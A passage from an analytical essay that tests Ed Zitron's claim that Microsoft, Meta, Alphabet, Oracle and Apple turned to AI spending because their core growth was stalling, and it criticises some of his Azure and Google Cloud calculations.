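| Microsoft | Fiscal 2024 | 12% | No |
| Meta | 2025 | 19% | No |
| Oracle (without Cerner) | Fiscal 2025 | 5% | Yes |
| Apple | None | – | – |

On this version, Zitron is right about two of the five companies that spent heavily. Apple also counts against him, because it grew slowly but never sharply increased its spending. Alphabet's result depends on using whole years. Its search growth was back to 13 percent by the last quarter of 2023, so a test using quarters would probably count Alphabet against him. Still, the result is better for Zitron than critics who look only at growth since 2023 would expect.

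Zitron's best reply to the growth figures is that the companies are more ordinary than those figures suggest. He now describes them as turning into "boring, slow-growth mainstays" that need two AI companies' spending to look exciting. He could add that growth gets harder as a company gets larger. Alphabet had $403 billion of revenue in 2025, so growing 10 percent in a year would take about another $40 billion. Few new products can bring in that much, and a chief executive might well see the problem years before it showed up in the accounts.

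Some of his numbers for this are too pessimistic. Zitron reports that OpenAI spent $17.2 billion on Azure in 2025, and calculates that without it Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud segment would have grown by 8 percent instead of 26 percent. But he subtracts OpenAI's spending from 2025 and not from 2024, as if OpenAI had spent nothing on Azure that year. If it had spent $5 billion in 2024, for example, the rest of the segment would have grown by 14 percent.

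Zitron also suggests that Google Cloud's growth may stall in the next year without Anthropic and OpenAI, but his own figures show the rest of Google Cloud growing 16 percent, from about $76.5 billion in 2026 to $89.1 billion in 2027. His better argument is that much of this remainder also depends on AI, because it comes from Vertex, the service through which Google sells access to AI models, including Anthropic's. He reports that UBS expects the non-AI part of Google Cloud to stay roughly flat through 2028.

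That forecast could be proved wrong, which makes it more useful than saying that the core businesses will decline eventually. But even if it proves right, the old cloud business may be flat because customers moved their budgets to AI. The stagnation would then be a result of the AI boom, not the reason Google joined it.
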